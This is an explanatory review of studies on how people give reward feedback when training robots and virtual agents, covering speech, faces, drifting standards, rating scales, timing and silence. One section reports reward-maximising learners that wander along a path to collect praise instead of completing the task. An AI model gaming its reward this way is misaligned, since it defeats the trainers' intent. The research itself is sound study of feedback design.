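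Nobody in this study broke a rule, since there was none about when to speak or what to talk about. Ordinary speech simply does not fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Replacing the remote with a microphone would bring trainers' favourite channel into the protocol, but the program would then have to separate direction and guidance from reward. The strong emotion in trainers' speech could make errors worse. If the program converts an excited tone into a large positive number, an enthusiastic "yes, yes, keep going!" becomes strong praise for whatever the robot did last.

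### Only "yes" and "no"

In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024), 14 trainers were allowed to say only "yes" and "no" while a simulated robot moved around a grid. The robot had to deliver a nut to a squirrel and avoid three bombs. A second participant, who could hear the trainer but did not know the task, steered the robot, while the trainer believed that a program was listening.

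The researchers were interested in prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, so they encouraged trainers to vary it. They asked trainers to speak as they would to a two-year-old and told them that the robot would take account of how they spoke. They allowed only the words "yes" and "no".

Trainers did make other sounds. Knierim and colleagues filtered out everything except the two words before analysing the recordings, and they mention that the discarded speech was mostly non-verbal sounds. Some of it was apparently words, but they don't report how much. Even so, this suggests that people find it fairly easy to keep to two words, much easier than Austermann's participants found it to praise only by touch. The comparison is loose because her participants were also using their voices to give orders.

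The way trainers said the permitted words carried information beyond plus or minus. For 13 of the 14 trainers, "yes" and "no" differed significantly in loudness, and "no" was generally louder. Pitch differed significantly for only seven. Some of the loudness difference may come from the words themselves, since "yes" ends in a quiet hiss that lowers its average loudness. Trainers read a paragraph aloud beforehand, which gives a baseline for each voice but does not correct for this difference between the words.

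It is less certain that a trainer's tone reflects how good an action was. Knierim and colleagues compared prosody with each action's advantage, a measure of how far the action falls short of the best one available. Loudness was significantly related to advantage for three of the 14 trainers, and for one of them the relation ran in the opposite direction to the other two. There was no significant relation across the group. Even the positive results are hard to attribute to tone, because the researchers had multiplied loudness by +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A trainer who spoke at a constant volume would therefore still produce a positive correlation by using the right word.

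Restricting the vocabulary doesn't limit feedback to past events either. In a second study by the same group, one person demonstrated three Atari games to a learning program and commented with the same two words, both to react to what had just happened and to anticipate what was coming. "Yes" can mean either "well done" or "go on", as a green box could in Sophie's Kitchen. But this person was playing and talking at once, and may have behaved differently from a trainer who only watches.

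### Faces behind the keyboard

Trainers can obey a ban on talking, at least if they remember it, but they have much less control over their faces, and experimenters are unlikely to forbid smiling. In the largest study to film trainers' faces, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained a character in a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros*. They pressed one key to send +1 and another to send −1. The learning program used TAMER, the method from the Nexi experiments.

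The researchers told about half of the visitors to use only the keys and did not mention facial expressions. They told the rest that their faces would count too, with happy expressions as positive reward and sad ones as negative. Only the keypresses actually trained the character, but a camera filmed everyone.

Visitors in the second group tended to exaggerate their expressions, which let a computer model predict more accurately from the face whether the person was pressing the positive or the negative key. This helps a designer who wants readable faces, but it also means that the expressions people make on request differ from those they would show anyway. Posing also takes effort, and Li and colleagues gave nobody a practice session because they worried that people would get tired of making faces.

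It is debatable whether facial expressions were off-protocol signals when visitors had heard nothing about faces. Someone who pats AIBO and says "very good!" is addressing the robot, but a wince when Mario falls into a pit may be addressed to nobody, like a wince at a film. Visitors also had other things to react to, because families and friends trained side by side and some saw a leaderboard with everyone's scores. Faces became more expressive under competition, and a boy who has just dropped below his sister may frown for reasons unrelated to Mario's last jump. However, prediction from the face also improved under competition, so at least some of the extra expression matched the keypresses.

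The analysis covers only the visitors who more or less followed the instructions. Li and colleagues discarded the data of 63 people, 10 of them for reasons such as a missing consent form or a lost connection. The other 53, about 9% of all participants, had not fully understood the instructions, had got stuck and pressed the two keys alternately in quick succession, or had interrupted their relatives. Li and colleagues did not report separate counts for these three groups, which would have been valuable from a sample this large.

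Other researchers still study such reactions as something a robot could use. Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, says in Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) that she wants robots to learn better from the way people naturally teach, including both implicit and explicit feedback. This research encourages the extra signals, so it is unlikely to show how often trainers would produce them against instructions.

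### What the robot seems able to notice

The signals people add depend partly on the robot's body. In the experiment at Honda, six participants worked with AIBO and ten with a child-sized humanoid. Both robots were within reach, and the instructions allowed speech, gesture and touch. In *Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid*, Austermann, Yamada and colleagues (2010) report that five of the six touched AIBO as a reward, but only one of the ten touched the humanoid. If the robot's shape made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. People also tended to thank the humanoid but tell AIBO that it had done well. A touch rule like the one in the pilot would presumably feel even less natural with a humanoid, and trainers might replace the touch with speech more often.

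People also adjust their feedback depending on whether the robot responds. In early trials, Knierim and colleagues used a simulated robot that followed a fixed path whatever the trainer said, and found that trainers toned down their prosody. This was one reason they had a person control the robot. Similarly, many people in Sophie's Kitchen stopped giving object-specific rewards that had no visible effect. In Austermann's pilot, by contrast, AIBO responded to speech throughout, so participants had good reason to keep talking to it.

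No published study appears to have counted how often people talk to a robot when they hold a remote and know that the robot has no microphone. They might stop within minutes, or they might keep talking, since people also talk to cars and computers that can't hear them.

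## Does the same behaviour earn the same reward throughout a session?

Trainers toned down their voices for a robot that ignored them, so the robot's behaviour changed how they gave feedback. A robot's behaviour can also change the standard trainers apply. A trainer may use only the prescribed button, judge only past actions, and still hold the robot to a different standard later in the session. This would be drift, a change during a session in how the trainer uses the signal while the instructions stay the same.

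Q-learning works poorly when a trainer's feedback drifts, even if the trainer means well. Suppose that a run of Nexi's task ends when it drives the final stretch up to the object. No later reward follows, so with a step size of 0.3 each update moves the table entry for that action 30% of the way toward the latest reward. After five presses of the plus button, the entry has risen from 0 to 0.83. Nexi now drives up reliably, so the trainer stops pressing because she has nothing left to teach. The program counts each silence as a reward of zero, and the entry falls to 0.58 and then 0.41. If turning right at that point has an entry of 0.5, Nexi now prefers to turn right.

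A trainer who becomes stricter causes a different error. Suppose she uses a slider to give +1 for a clumsy approach early on and +0.5 for a neat one later, because she has come to expect more. The program corrects the stored value of an action in a given state only when the robot repeats that action in that state, so the clumsy approach keeps its higher early value and ranks above the neat one.

Switching to an algorithm designed for human trainers may not solve this. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) explain in *How humans teach agents* that one such algorithm, TAMER, treats each reward as a sample of one scoring rule in the trainer's mind. If that rule changes during the session, TAMER averages over its different versions.

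A trainer may give smaller rewards because she is tired or bored, or because she is adapting to the learner and no longer thinks a routine success deserves much praise. Reward that varies with the robot's overall behaviour in this second way is called policy-dependent feedback. She may also have changed her mind about what she wants the robot to do. The log can look the same in all three cases, but two simple interventions should distinguish them.

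| Why rewards shrank | After a rest | After the robot gets worse again |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Rewards recover | Rewards stay weak |
| Adaptation to the learner | Rewards stay weak | Rewards for good actions recover |
| Changed goal | The new standard remains | The new standard remains |

### One step, three verdicts

The clearest evidence of policy-dependent feedback comes from an experiment in which MacGlashan and colleagues used a scripted virtual dog. Participants were told to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles. An "alright" dog went left and then up, which avoided the green tiles but took longer than necessary. A "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Before they started, participants saw examples of all three and learned which kind of dog they had.

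Each dog repeated its usual behaviour for two episodes, whatever the feedback. In the third episode every dog took the "alright" route, so all participants judged the same first step to the left. They rated this step on a slider from −50 to +50, labelled from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to treats.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean reward for the same step | Median |
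|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The typical trainer whose dog had behaved badly earlier praised the step, while the typical trainer in each of the other two groups scolded the dog for it. The "bad" group differed significantly from both other groups, which did not differ detectably from each other. Tiredness can't explain the difference, since all three groups had done the same amount of work.

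The evidence is stronger for the shift between groups than for the praise itself. In the "bad" group the mean was well below the median, so some people must have punished the step quite hard. The mean was significantly above zero in a one-sided test but would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. MacGlashan and colleagues give no group sizes with these results, but the means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest very roughly 15 to 20 people in each group.

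MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage over the learner's current policy: how much better or worse the action is than what the learner would normally do in that state. In symbols,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of state s if the learner carries on as usual. This predicts the praise for the improving dog. It fits the other two groups less well. An "alright" dog that takes its usual detour is doing exactly what it normally does, so its advantage is zero and its trainer should have left the slider near the middle. The "good" dog had become worse, so its trainers should have been the harshest. In fact the average was lowest for the "alright" dog.

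So trainers were probably comparing the dog's behaviour with the goal as well as with its past behaviour. They may also have been reacting to whether the dog responded to feedback. The "alright" dog had already made the same detour twice and ignored any feedback about it, which could have made trainers impatient, while the "bad" dog appeared to have learned something. The experiment doesn't separate rewards for improving from rewards for responding to feedback.

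The instructions did not prescribe a constant standard. Strictly, the goal implies that a step on a detour is wrong for any dog, but participants had just been told how good their dog was and shown the three levels of skill, which was close to an invitation to compare. Researchers could easily add a group told to judge each step as if the dog had no history, to test whether people follow such an instruction.

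### Smaller rewards for a dog that knows the way

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues followed trainers for longer. Participants taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden, and had to respond to every step with a slider. The dog's improvement was again scripted, so everyone saw the same performance. The program counted a shock as −1, praise as +0.5 and treats as +1.

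In the first version, 37 people trained the dog over eight short "game days". The dog moved at random at first and was flawless on the sixth and seventh days. Rewards for the correct steps before the last one fell by about 0.03 per day but were still around 0.65 on the final day. In the second version, with 41 people, the dog was flawless for seven days in a row. Rewards for these steps fell a little faster, by about 0.05 per day, from nearly the value of a treat to around 0.43 on the twelfth day, slightly less than the value of praise.

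Trainers knew how well the dog was doing. They rated its ability after each day, and in the first version their ratings correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the script would choose a correct action. They may have been worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the previous day. The 2019 paper reports a correlation of 0.44 for this, but *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had reported 0.85 for the same 37 people. The 2015 paper also describes some trainers as trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

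The protocol did not mention tapering rewards, but the instructions gave participants a good reason to do it. They said that the dog would have to do the task on its own three times after training, and that a bonus depended on how well it did. Anyone who has trained a real dog might reduce the treats before such a test.

Fatigue is hard to rule out as a cause of the gradual decline. Participants could not stop giving feedback, because they had to respond to every step. But the slider started in the middle each time, and a bored person may not drag it as far. However, even the longer version required no more than 64 responses, which is not a lot of work.

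On day 13 of that version, the dog became clumsy again, which is the relapse test from the table above. If trainers were adapting to the dog's ability, rewards for correct steps should have gone back up, but the analysis of rewards covers only days 2 to 12.

Trainers don't always taper their rewards. In Sophie's Kitchen, they gave reward more often as the session went on. But the number of responses and the average size of reward can change in opposite directions, so one can't substitute for the other.

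### Teachers, critics and a misbehaving pupil

If trainers reduce their feedback as a deliberate teaching method, people who don't believe they are teaching should have no reason to do so. Knox and colleagues tested something close to this with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling blocks together to complete rows. A TAMER program chose where to place each block. Undergraduates pressed one key to give positive feedback on the latest placement and another to give negative feedback. Repeated presses made the feedback stronger, up to a limit of 4.

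Twenty-seven students knew that the program was learning from them. Another 30 believed they were critiquing a recording of a learning program, although their feedback was training it too. The two groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 placements, and their programs ended up playing about equally well. On both measures, a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one. The researchers had mainly expected the students who knew they were teaching to cut back sharply on feedback once the program was playing reasonably well.

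This suggests that people who teach by reward behave much like people who comment on a performance, but it doesn't show that their standard stayed constant. Both groups watched a program that was learning, so the critics could have adjusted their expectations as the teachers did. Knox and colleagues measured how often people responded and how well the program learned, and neither measure shows whether the same placement earned the same reward early and late in a session.

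In a second experiment, the researchers made the program play worse when its trainer became less active. The program tracked how often the trainer responded, giving the latest moves so much weight that one skipped response after an unbroken run lowered the measure from 1 to 0.2. The lower the measure, the more likely the program was to choose a placement that it predicted the trainer would dislike. Thirty students trained this version. Another 30 trained a version that played badly just as much, but in response to a different trainer's activity. A further 19 trained a program that always chose the placement it rated best.

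This is another test of relapse. If trainers adapt to the learner, they should give more feedback again when it starts to play badly. Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The programs that misbehaved also learned less well. The misbehaving program appeared to get more feedback only when Knox and colleagues looked at successful trainers alone and left out the first part of the session. That comparison was between groups of 10 and 16 people and was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

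The evidence is too weak to support the claim in the paper's introduction that tying misbehaviour to the trainer's activity increases feedback. The researchers selected people by how well their programs had learned, because bad moves hardly stand out when a program plays badly anyway. But the misbehaviour itself affected how well the programs learned, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

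A small change in wording may have affected how often people responded more than the program's misbehaviour did. In the first experiment, the instructions were of the form "if it has made a good move, press" a given key. Students responded so often that the researchers changed this to "if you feel it is necessary to reward it" for the second experiment. The trainers of the well-behaved program then responded less often than the students in the first experiment had, although the learning program was the same. This wasn't a randomised comparison, because the experiments were separate, but one would expect the new wording to reduce responses.

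A trainer who doesn't reward a good move because the program now makes it every time has broken the rule under the first wording but followed it under the second, since she no longer feels that the reward is necessary. An experimenter who wants a constant standard should avoid the second wording. Even the first doesn't define a good move, and a trainer's standard for one can rise as the program improves.

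All these sessions were short, and an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce the loss of interest that people may feel after living with a learning robot for months. Isbell and colleagues observed habituation among users of Cobot, a program in an online chat world that learned from its users' rewards. People who came there to chat were probably freer to lose interest in training than paid participants who have to answer before the next step appears. Habituation also differs from tiredness, because rest does little to restore a program's novelty.

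### Payment or comment?

Ho and colleagues argue that trainers don't treat reward as Q-learning does because they mostly use it to communicate. A biscuit can be an incentive for a dog to repeat an action, which is how Q-learning treats reward. It can also be a message that the action was correct, which the dog is supposed to understand and act on.

When a task has several steps, treating praise as a message can lead to different behaviour from treating it as something to collect. If a trainer praises every correct step along the path to a house, a dog that understands the message will walk to the house, while a dog that collects praise will get more of it by going round in a loop and never arriving.

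In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs, so no dog had a history that could affect the judgement. The researchers also asked them which combinations of scolding, praise, shocks and treats a dog would find worthwhile. Going by the participants' answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that would make it worthwhile for a dog to go round in a loop. The instructions were to train the dogs for a task and didn't mention loops, so only someone who thought of feedback as rewards and penalties that add up would have noticed the problem.

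The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people and two new scales, because a scolding is arguably a message by nature, whereas a shock is a punishment that needs no interpretation. One scale offered only physical consequences, from a shock and a tap to a rub and a biscuit, and the other only words. The result was almost the same: 36 of 40 people created such loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one. People seem to view punishment similarly in general. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

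If trainers use reward to communicate, much of the drift is unsurprising. A trainer who has told the dog ten times that a step is right has little reason to repeat it as emphatically. Ho and colleagues also cite research by Meyer on how people interpret praise. When learners believe that a teacher already knows their ability, they tend to respond badly to praise and well to criticism, presumably because people rarely praise an expert for something easy. A trainer with the same intuition would hold back praise from a capable robot out of something like respect.

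However, the researchers' own formal model does not predict that rewards will shrink. In the model's simplest form, a reward means that the action matches the behaviour the trainer wants, which is as true on the twelfth day as on the first. The researchers acknowledged in 2015 that the model would have to include the learner's history to explain the shrinking rewards. The loops are therefore good evidence that people don't think of reward purely as payment, but explaining the drift also requires an assumption about what the trainer thinks the learner already knows.

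### When the lesson goes wrong

In the third set of experiments, the learner actually learned from feedback and could learn the wrong behaviour. Ho and colleagues recruited 180 people for each of three versions and, within each version, assigned each person to one of six learning programs. Four of the programs treated feedback as reward to maximise, and two treated it as information about which actions were correct. Participants again expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner later did on its own.

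The learners that interpreted feedback as information generally mastered the whole task. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they often wandered along it for more praise and did not enter the house. Their trainers could see this over ten game days and had a financial reason to try something else.

Trainers did not reduce their rewards for the steps along the path. In the first version, they gave slightly more to the programs that were best at exploiting them. In the second, the researchers removed the random moves that might have hidden what the dog had learned, and the trainers still didn't withdraw the rewards. In the third, a four-year-old boy called Alex replaced the dog and had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The pattern of feedback again did not differ detectably between learners.

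The task could be taught. In simulations, all six programs learned it from a teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps backward or into the garden. But a human trainer would first have had to realise that the dog was collecting praise. With up to ten steps a day, she had at most 100 chances to respond, and in most of them the dog's behaviour looked partly right. More experience, or a hint about how the dog learned, might have led people to change their method.

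These results show that trainers adjust how much praise they think an action deserves to suit the learner's ability, but don't readily redesign their feedback when the learner misinterprets it. Designers probably can't rely on people to notice a problem with the algorithm and compensate for it.

They also complicate the explanation of the shrinking rewards. If rewards shrink because the learner has mastered the task, they should shrink faster for a successful learner than for a failing one. The day-to-day change did not differ detectably between learners in any of the three versions, which could mean that time matters more than progress. But the analysis covered only rewards for steps along the path, which even the failing learners had mastered, so the trainers may have been responding to the part of the task that was going well.

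### Mistakes change the kind of feedback

A robot's mistakes can also change which signals people want to send. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 62 people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. The robot added the right ingredient in two videos, and in the other four it failed to grip a cup, spilled onions, poured from an empty cup or added dishwasher pods. Participants saw the videos in varying orders, so fatigue should not have affected their responses to errors more than their responses to successes.

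Thirty-two participants could choose between rating the robot as good or bad and telling it what movement to make. They tended to rate successes and give instructions after errors. When the robot made an error, they also took longer to respond and marked a shorter stretch of the video as the part their feedback was about. The other 30 typed whatever they liked. They wrote more about errors and marked somewhat shorter stretches for them, but did not take longer to respond. The paper's summary that people spend more time teaching a robot that makes errors therefore holds only for the first group.

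The prompt was "Please help the robot perform better", and the interface offered instructions, so none of this broke a rule. Huang and colleagues also did not test whether people's standard changes, because each video showed a different behaviour and the robot never learned. Their result is still relevant to a protocol that allows only reward. A new robot makes most of its mistakes early on, which is when a trainer would most like to tell it what to do. If she has only a plus and a minus button, more of her early presses may be attempts to instruct the robot, and more of her later ones judgements of its behaviour. The same press could then mean different things at different points in the session, even if she never changes her mind about what is good.

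People used the good/bad rating more often after the worst mistake, the one with the dishwasher pods, than after the other errors. One participant explained that the robot's problem was a missing concept rather than a wrong movement, and that this was hard to teach through a series of instructions. A bad rating can therefore mean "you moved wrongly" or "you have misunderstood the task", and a program that lowers one table entry treats both alike.

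Some people who could type freely also encouraged the robot after a failure. When it missed the tomatoes, one wrote "you'll get it next time". With a two-button remote, that person might have pressed plus, and the program would have recorded a reward for failing to close the gripper. A few minutes later, someone who had lost patience might have pressed minus for the same failure.

### A new goal or a higher standard

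A trainer can raise her standard without changing her goal. The trainer of the virtual dog who punishes a detour she once praised may have wanted the shortest route from the start and accepted the detour as a step towards it. MacGlashan and colleagues regard this as a useful strategy because it guides the learner long before it can do the whole task. The learner can benefit only if its algorithm allows for a changing standard, as their own method, COACH, is designed to do.

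Some trainers may treat such stages as goals in themselves. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with 24 dogs, a group of 16 people rewarded nearly any step on the path, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. The researchers suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the house for later. Each dog took only one step, so the experiment had no later stage in which to check this. These people may instead have expected the dogs to learn what a path is and apply that everywhere.

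A trainer may also express new preferences once the robot succeeds. When Huang and colleagues' robot added the right ingredient, one participant remarked that it should have started with the tomatoes, and another that it should pour into the centre of the bowl. In a longer session, such a person might begin to punish an otherwise good pour for being off-centre. She would then be teaching a slightly different task, so her old standard would not return after she rested or the robot relapsed.

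An experimenter can't detect a change like this from the button presses alone. They would have to ask trainers, before and after the session, what they want the robot to do, and compare the answers. Ho and colleagues asked before training began. Five of the 16 people who rewarded any step on the path had left the house out of their description of the goal, so their standard may have differed from the experimenter's before they gave the first reward.

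## Do people use the rating scale, the timing and silence as the designer intended?

A trainer can share the experimenter's goal and still use the rating scale in a way the designer did not expect. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people rate a robot playing Set, a card game in which every selection is either right or wrong. Participants saw the right answer on their screen before the robot began, but they had to decide for themselves how much credit a wrong answer deserved.

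### How much is a wrong answer worth?

The symbols on Set cards vary in number, shape, colour and fill. Three cards form a set if each of these features is either the same on all three or different on all three. Each board had twelve cards and exactly one set, so 219 of the 220 possible selections of three cards were wrong.

A wrong selection can come close in two ways. It can include up to two of the three cards in the solution, and it can satisfy the rule for up to three of the four features. Georgiou and colleagues call the number of correct cards c and the number of features that satisfy the rule f. One attempt can have a higher c but a lower f than another. Suppose the robot picks two of the right cards but breaks the rule for all four features (c = 2, f = 0). On another attempt, it picks none of the right cards but satisfies the rule for three features (c = 0, f = 3). A trainer who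 cares about finding the solution on this board will score the first attempt higher, while one who cares about the rules of the game will prefer the second.

The experimenter told participants that they were helping the robot learn, and asked for a score from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) after every selection. The instructions included no guidance on how to choose a score. The robot made 34 scripted selections over eight boards. Only the order of the boards varied between participants, so differences in the scores came mainly from the participants themselves.

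Participants gave successes an average score of 9.87, with very little variation. Failures averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36, and every participant scored some failures higher than others. To find out what participants were giving credit for, the researchers fitted a separate linear formula to each person's scores, with one weight for c and one for f. Only the weight on f was statistically significant for seven people, only the weight on c for nine, and both weights for 20. The interviews afterwards were consistent with these results.

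The exact split is uncertain because each person gave 34 scores, too few to reliably detect a small weight. Some of the 16 people who seemed to consider just one feature of a wrong answer probably considered the other a little. But the formulas accounted for an average of 84% of the variation in a person's scores, so people were applying fairly stable rules of their own.

People used the scale differently without breaking the protocol. A 6 could mean "two of the cards are right" from one person and "three of the features are right" from another, but a designer who checked only whether people entered a number from 1 to 10 after every selection would have found nothing wrong.

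The difference can greatly affect how well a learner performs. Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score 10 million simulated boards, reduced to eight cards, and trained a neural network on the scores. On new boards, the networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. Any formula with positive weights gives its highest score to the right answer, so the networks presumably differed because some ways of scoring failures were much harder to learn from. Participants who knew about machine learning did not have detectably better formulas. However, the networks learned from straight-line approximations of people's scores, and the scores themselves might have produced a narrower or wider range of results.

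A scale from 1 to 10 also gives the trainer no way to punish. Georgiou and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, but if a designer used these scores directly as rewards in Q-learning, the robot would get more reward by failing before it succeeded. At the average scores and a discount factor of 0.75, finding the set immediately yields a discounted total of 9.87, while failing three times first yields about 13.9. A trainer who gives a poor attempt a 4 surely doesn't mean to encourage more poor attempts.

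### Rating the same clip twice

Designers often prefer two buttons to a numerical scale because they expect people to use numbers inconsistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this expectation with 90 online workers, who watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred. The researchers didn't mention this, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand had not noticed.

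The table compares each person's two ratings of the same clip. The last column gives the calculated agreement for someone who chooses at random, with every option equally likely.

| Rating | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

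Almost a quarter of the good/bad ratings changed, although the clip was the same and the task was about as simple as a robot's task can be. Yu and colleagues conclude that numbers are no less consistent than two buttons if one tolerates small mismatches. Two points is a generous tolerance, since it treats a 4 and a 6 as the same opinion. Still, the comparison isn't rigged in favour of numbers, because random answers would agree less often on the numerical scale than on the buttons. (Real chance agreement is higher than the table shows for both, as people favour some answers over others.)

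The repeated clips also isolate drift in people's ratings, because the robot's behaviour could not have changed. Fifteen of the 45 people who rated with two buttons and 27 of the 45 who used numbers gave significantly different ratings in the second half. Among everyone whose average moved noticeably, 48 became more generous and 26 stricter. Rewards for the virtual dog that had mastered its path did not show this upward trend. Yu and colleagues suggest that people expected the robot to do well at such a simple task, but that expectation should have raised their ratings in the first half as well.

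Ratings varied even more between people than within the same person. In the two-button group, a typical participant's overall pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others. In the numerical group, the figure was 84%. Fixing the meaning of a number in advance is therefore risky. The TAMER algorithm performs poorly when rewards are never negative, so for one comparison the researchers subtracted 5 from every rating. A 6 then counts as mild praise, even from someone who gives most clips an 8.

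They then tried a filter that sorts each person's ratings into a favourable and an unfavourable group according to how that person uses the scale. Robots trained on the filtered ratings scored 5.12 points higher than robots trained on numeric ratings with 5 subtracted, and 4.22 points higher than robots trained on good/bad ratings. Scores on the task could range from −50 to 14. The numeric ratings therefore contained more usable information than the good/bad ratings, but only after the program had estimated what each person meant by them.

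### Ratings on request and ratings by choice

In both of these experiments, people rated one action after another, so they did not choose when to respond. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared people who answered on request with people who chose their own moments. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop, while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates. They rated the robot as a side task, using a box that had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button and displayed the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?"

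For one group, the box appeared at every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other group could open it whenever they wanted. Of the 48 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded four who gave no feedback and analysed the other 44.

| | Prompted | Self-initiated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.76 | 2.4 |
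| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |
| Relation to how safe people felt | None detectable | Safer people gave more positive ratings |

The last row uses a questionnaire about perceived safety that participants filled in after the session. Among participants who chose when to give ratings, those who had felt less safe gave a smaller share of positive ones. The ratings of prompted participants were practically unrelated to how safe they had felt. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups in this relationship runs from 0.13 to 1.9 on the statistical model's scale, which excludes zero but leaves its size very uncertain.

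Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that self-initiated ratings are more sensitive than prompted ones to actual physical threats, measured by how soon the robot would have hit someone if it had kept going. Their estimates don't support this. The interval for the difference includes zero, and the estimated difference is in the opposite direction. As the threat to the participant rose, a thumbs-up became slightly less likely in the prompted group but not in the self-initiated group.

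The researchers mention two weaknesses in the prompted condition. The box appeared as the robot completed a delivery, so people may have rewarded the finished job instead of judging the distance. The wording was also a problem, because an automatic stop prevented collisions, which made the distance always technically "sufficient". Someone who felt crowded but pressed thumbs-up may have been answering the question as written. But both groups saw the same question, so the wording alone can't explain why they differed.

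When people choose when to rate the robot, their timing is also informative. A person busy with crates who stops to open a rating box probably has something to say, and in this experiment unprompted ratings were more often complaints than prompted ones were. A designer who lets people choose the moment will get more informative ratings but can't assume that their average fairly represents the robot's behaviour. Prompts at fixed points avoid this problem, though they may miss every moment that bothered anyone.

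The paper doesn't report which group the four people who gave no feedback were in. They were probably in the self-initiated group, since everyone else was repeatedly shown the question. The paper lists 23 people in the self-initiated group and 21 in the prompted group, but the reported averages only work out to whole numbers of ratings if these sizes are swapped. With 21 people in the self-initiated group, adding the four silent ones would lower its average from 5.24 ratings to 4.4. It is debatable whether their silence broke a rule. Participants were supposed to rate the robot, but the self-initiated group was free to decide when, and some may have kept waiting for a reason to do it.

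### Late, wrong and repeated presses

Trainers usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so a designer can credit each press to what the robot was doing, for example, half a second earlier. This leaves an error of at most 0.3 seconds either way. That rarely matters for Nexi, whose actions are long, but on the TurtleBot 0.3 seconds covers about nine decisions.

A fixed correction for delay also works only if people react equally fast to everything. Some of the people who watched Huang's salad-making robot took longer to respond to its errors than to its successes. If this also happens in live training, a correction that matches the delay before praise will attach blame to something the robot did after its mistake.

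Longer actions make feedback easier to time, but timing can still be difficult. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014), trainers had about two seconds per action. They had to teach a virtual dog in the middle of a field to run towards a rat that approached from one of the four edges. They could press one key for reward, another for punishment, or do nothing. One participant found the task frustrating at first because "my timing was off on the reward and punishment".

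The right direction was obvious in this task, so the researchers could check every press. They estimate that people gave the wrong signal about 8.5% of the time in their first two studies, and 3.4% of the time in part of a third with online workers. Some of these errors must have been late presses that counted towards the next rat. Others were slips. One person admitted to "hitting the wrong buttons" at first. The estimates don't separate these two kinds of error, and they cover only actions that received a signal. They still show that people can use plus and minus quite accurately when the task is simple and they agree with the experimenter about what is correct.

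Speed may also cause trouble because a trainer who sees no immediate change is likely to press again. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) had 30 online workers train a virtual dog to carry out commands in a simulated house, such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. Training succeeded in 77.8% of tasks when the dog took small steps in quick succession, compared with 91% to 93% for the other combinations of step size and speed, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The researchers noticed that people gave more feedback per action in the small, fast setting, which could plausibly explain the lower success rate. If a trainer punishes one mistake twice, the first punishment makes the dog plan something else, and the second can then count against the new plan before the dog has tried it.

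### Two opposite meanings of silence

In the paper on their learning algorithm, Loftin and colleagues report that participants in the rat task were told to provide "rewards and/or punishments". Trainers were therefore free to stay silent, but going by the papers' descriptions of the instructions, they were not told what silence would mean to the dog. Peng and colleagues point out that a trainer who neither rewards nor punishes a dog may want it to try something else, or may want it to carry on and earn its reward later.

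The researchers sorted training sessions by what the trainer did more than half the time after correct actions and after wrong ones. The table shows the results for the first two studies of the rat task (which included many amateur dog trainers), the third study (with online workers) and the house task.

| Trainer's usual response | Rat task, students and dog trainers | Rat task, online workers | House task, online workers |
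|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct actions, punishes wrong ones | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) | 5 (2%) |
| Rewards correct actions, silent after wrong ones | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) | 11 (4%) |
| Silent after correct actions, punishes wrong ones | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 42 (14%) |
| Silent after both | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) | 249 (81%) |
| Sessions | 227 | 519 | 307 |

These are sessions, not people. About 100 people produced the first 227. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) call them training sessions in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, although the earlier paper on the algorithm called them participants. A few people with a strong preference for one strategy could have contributed several sessions each.

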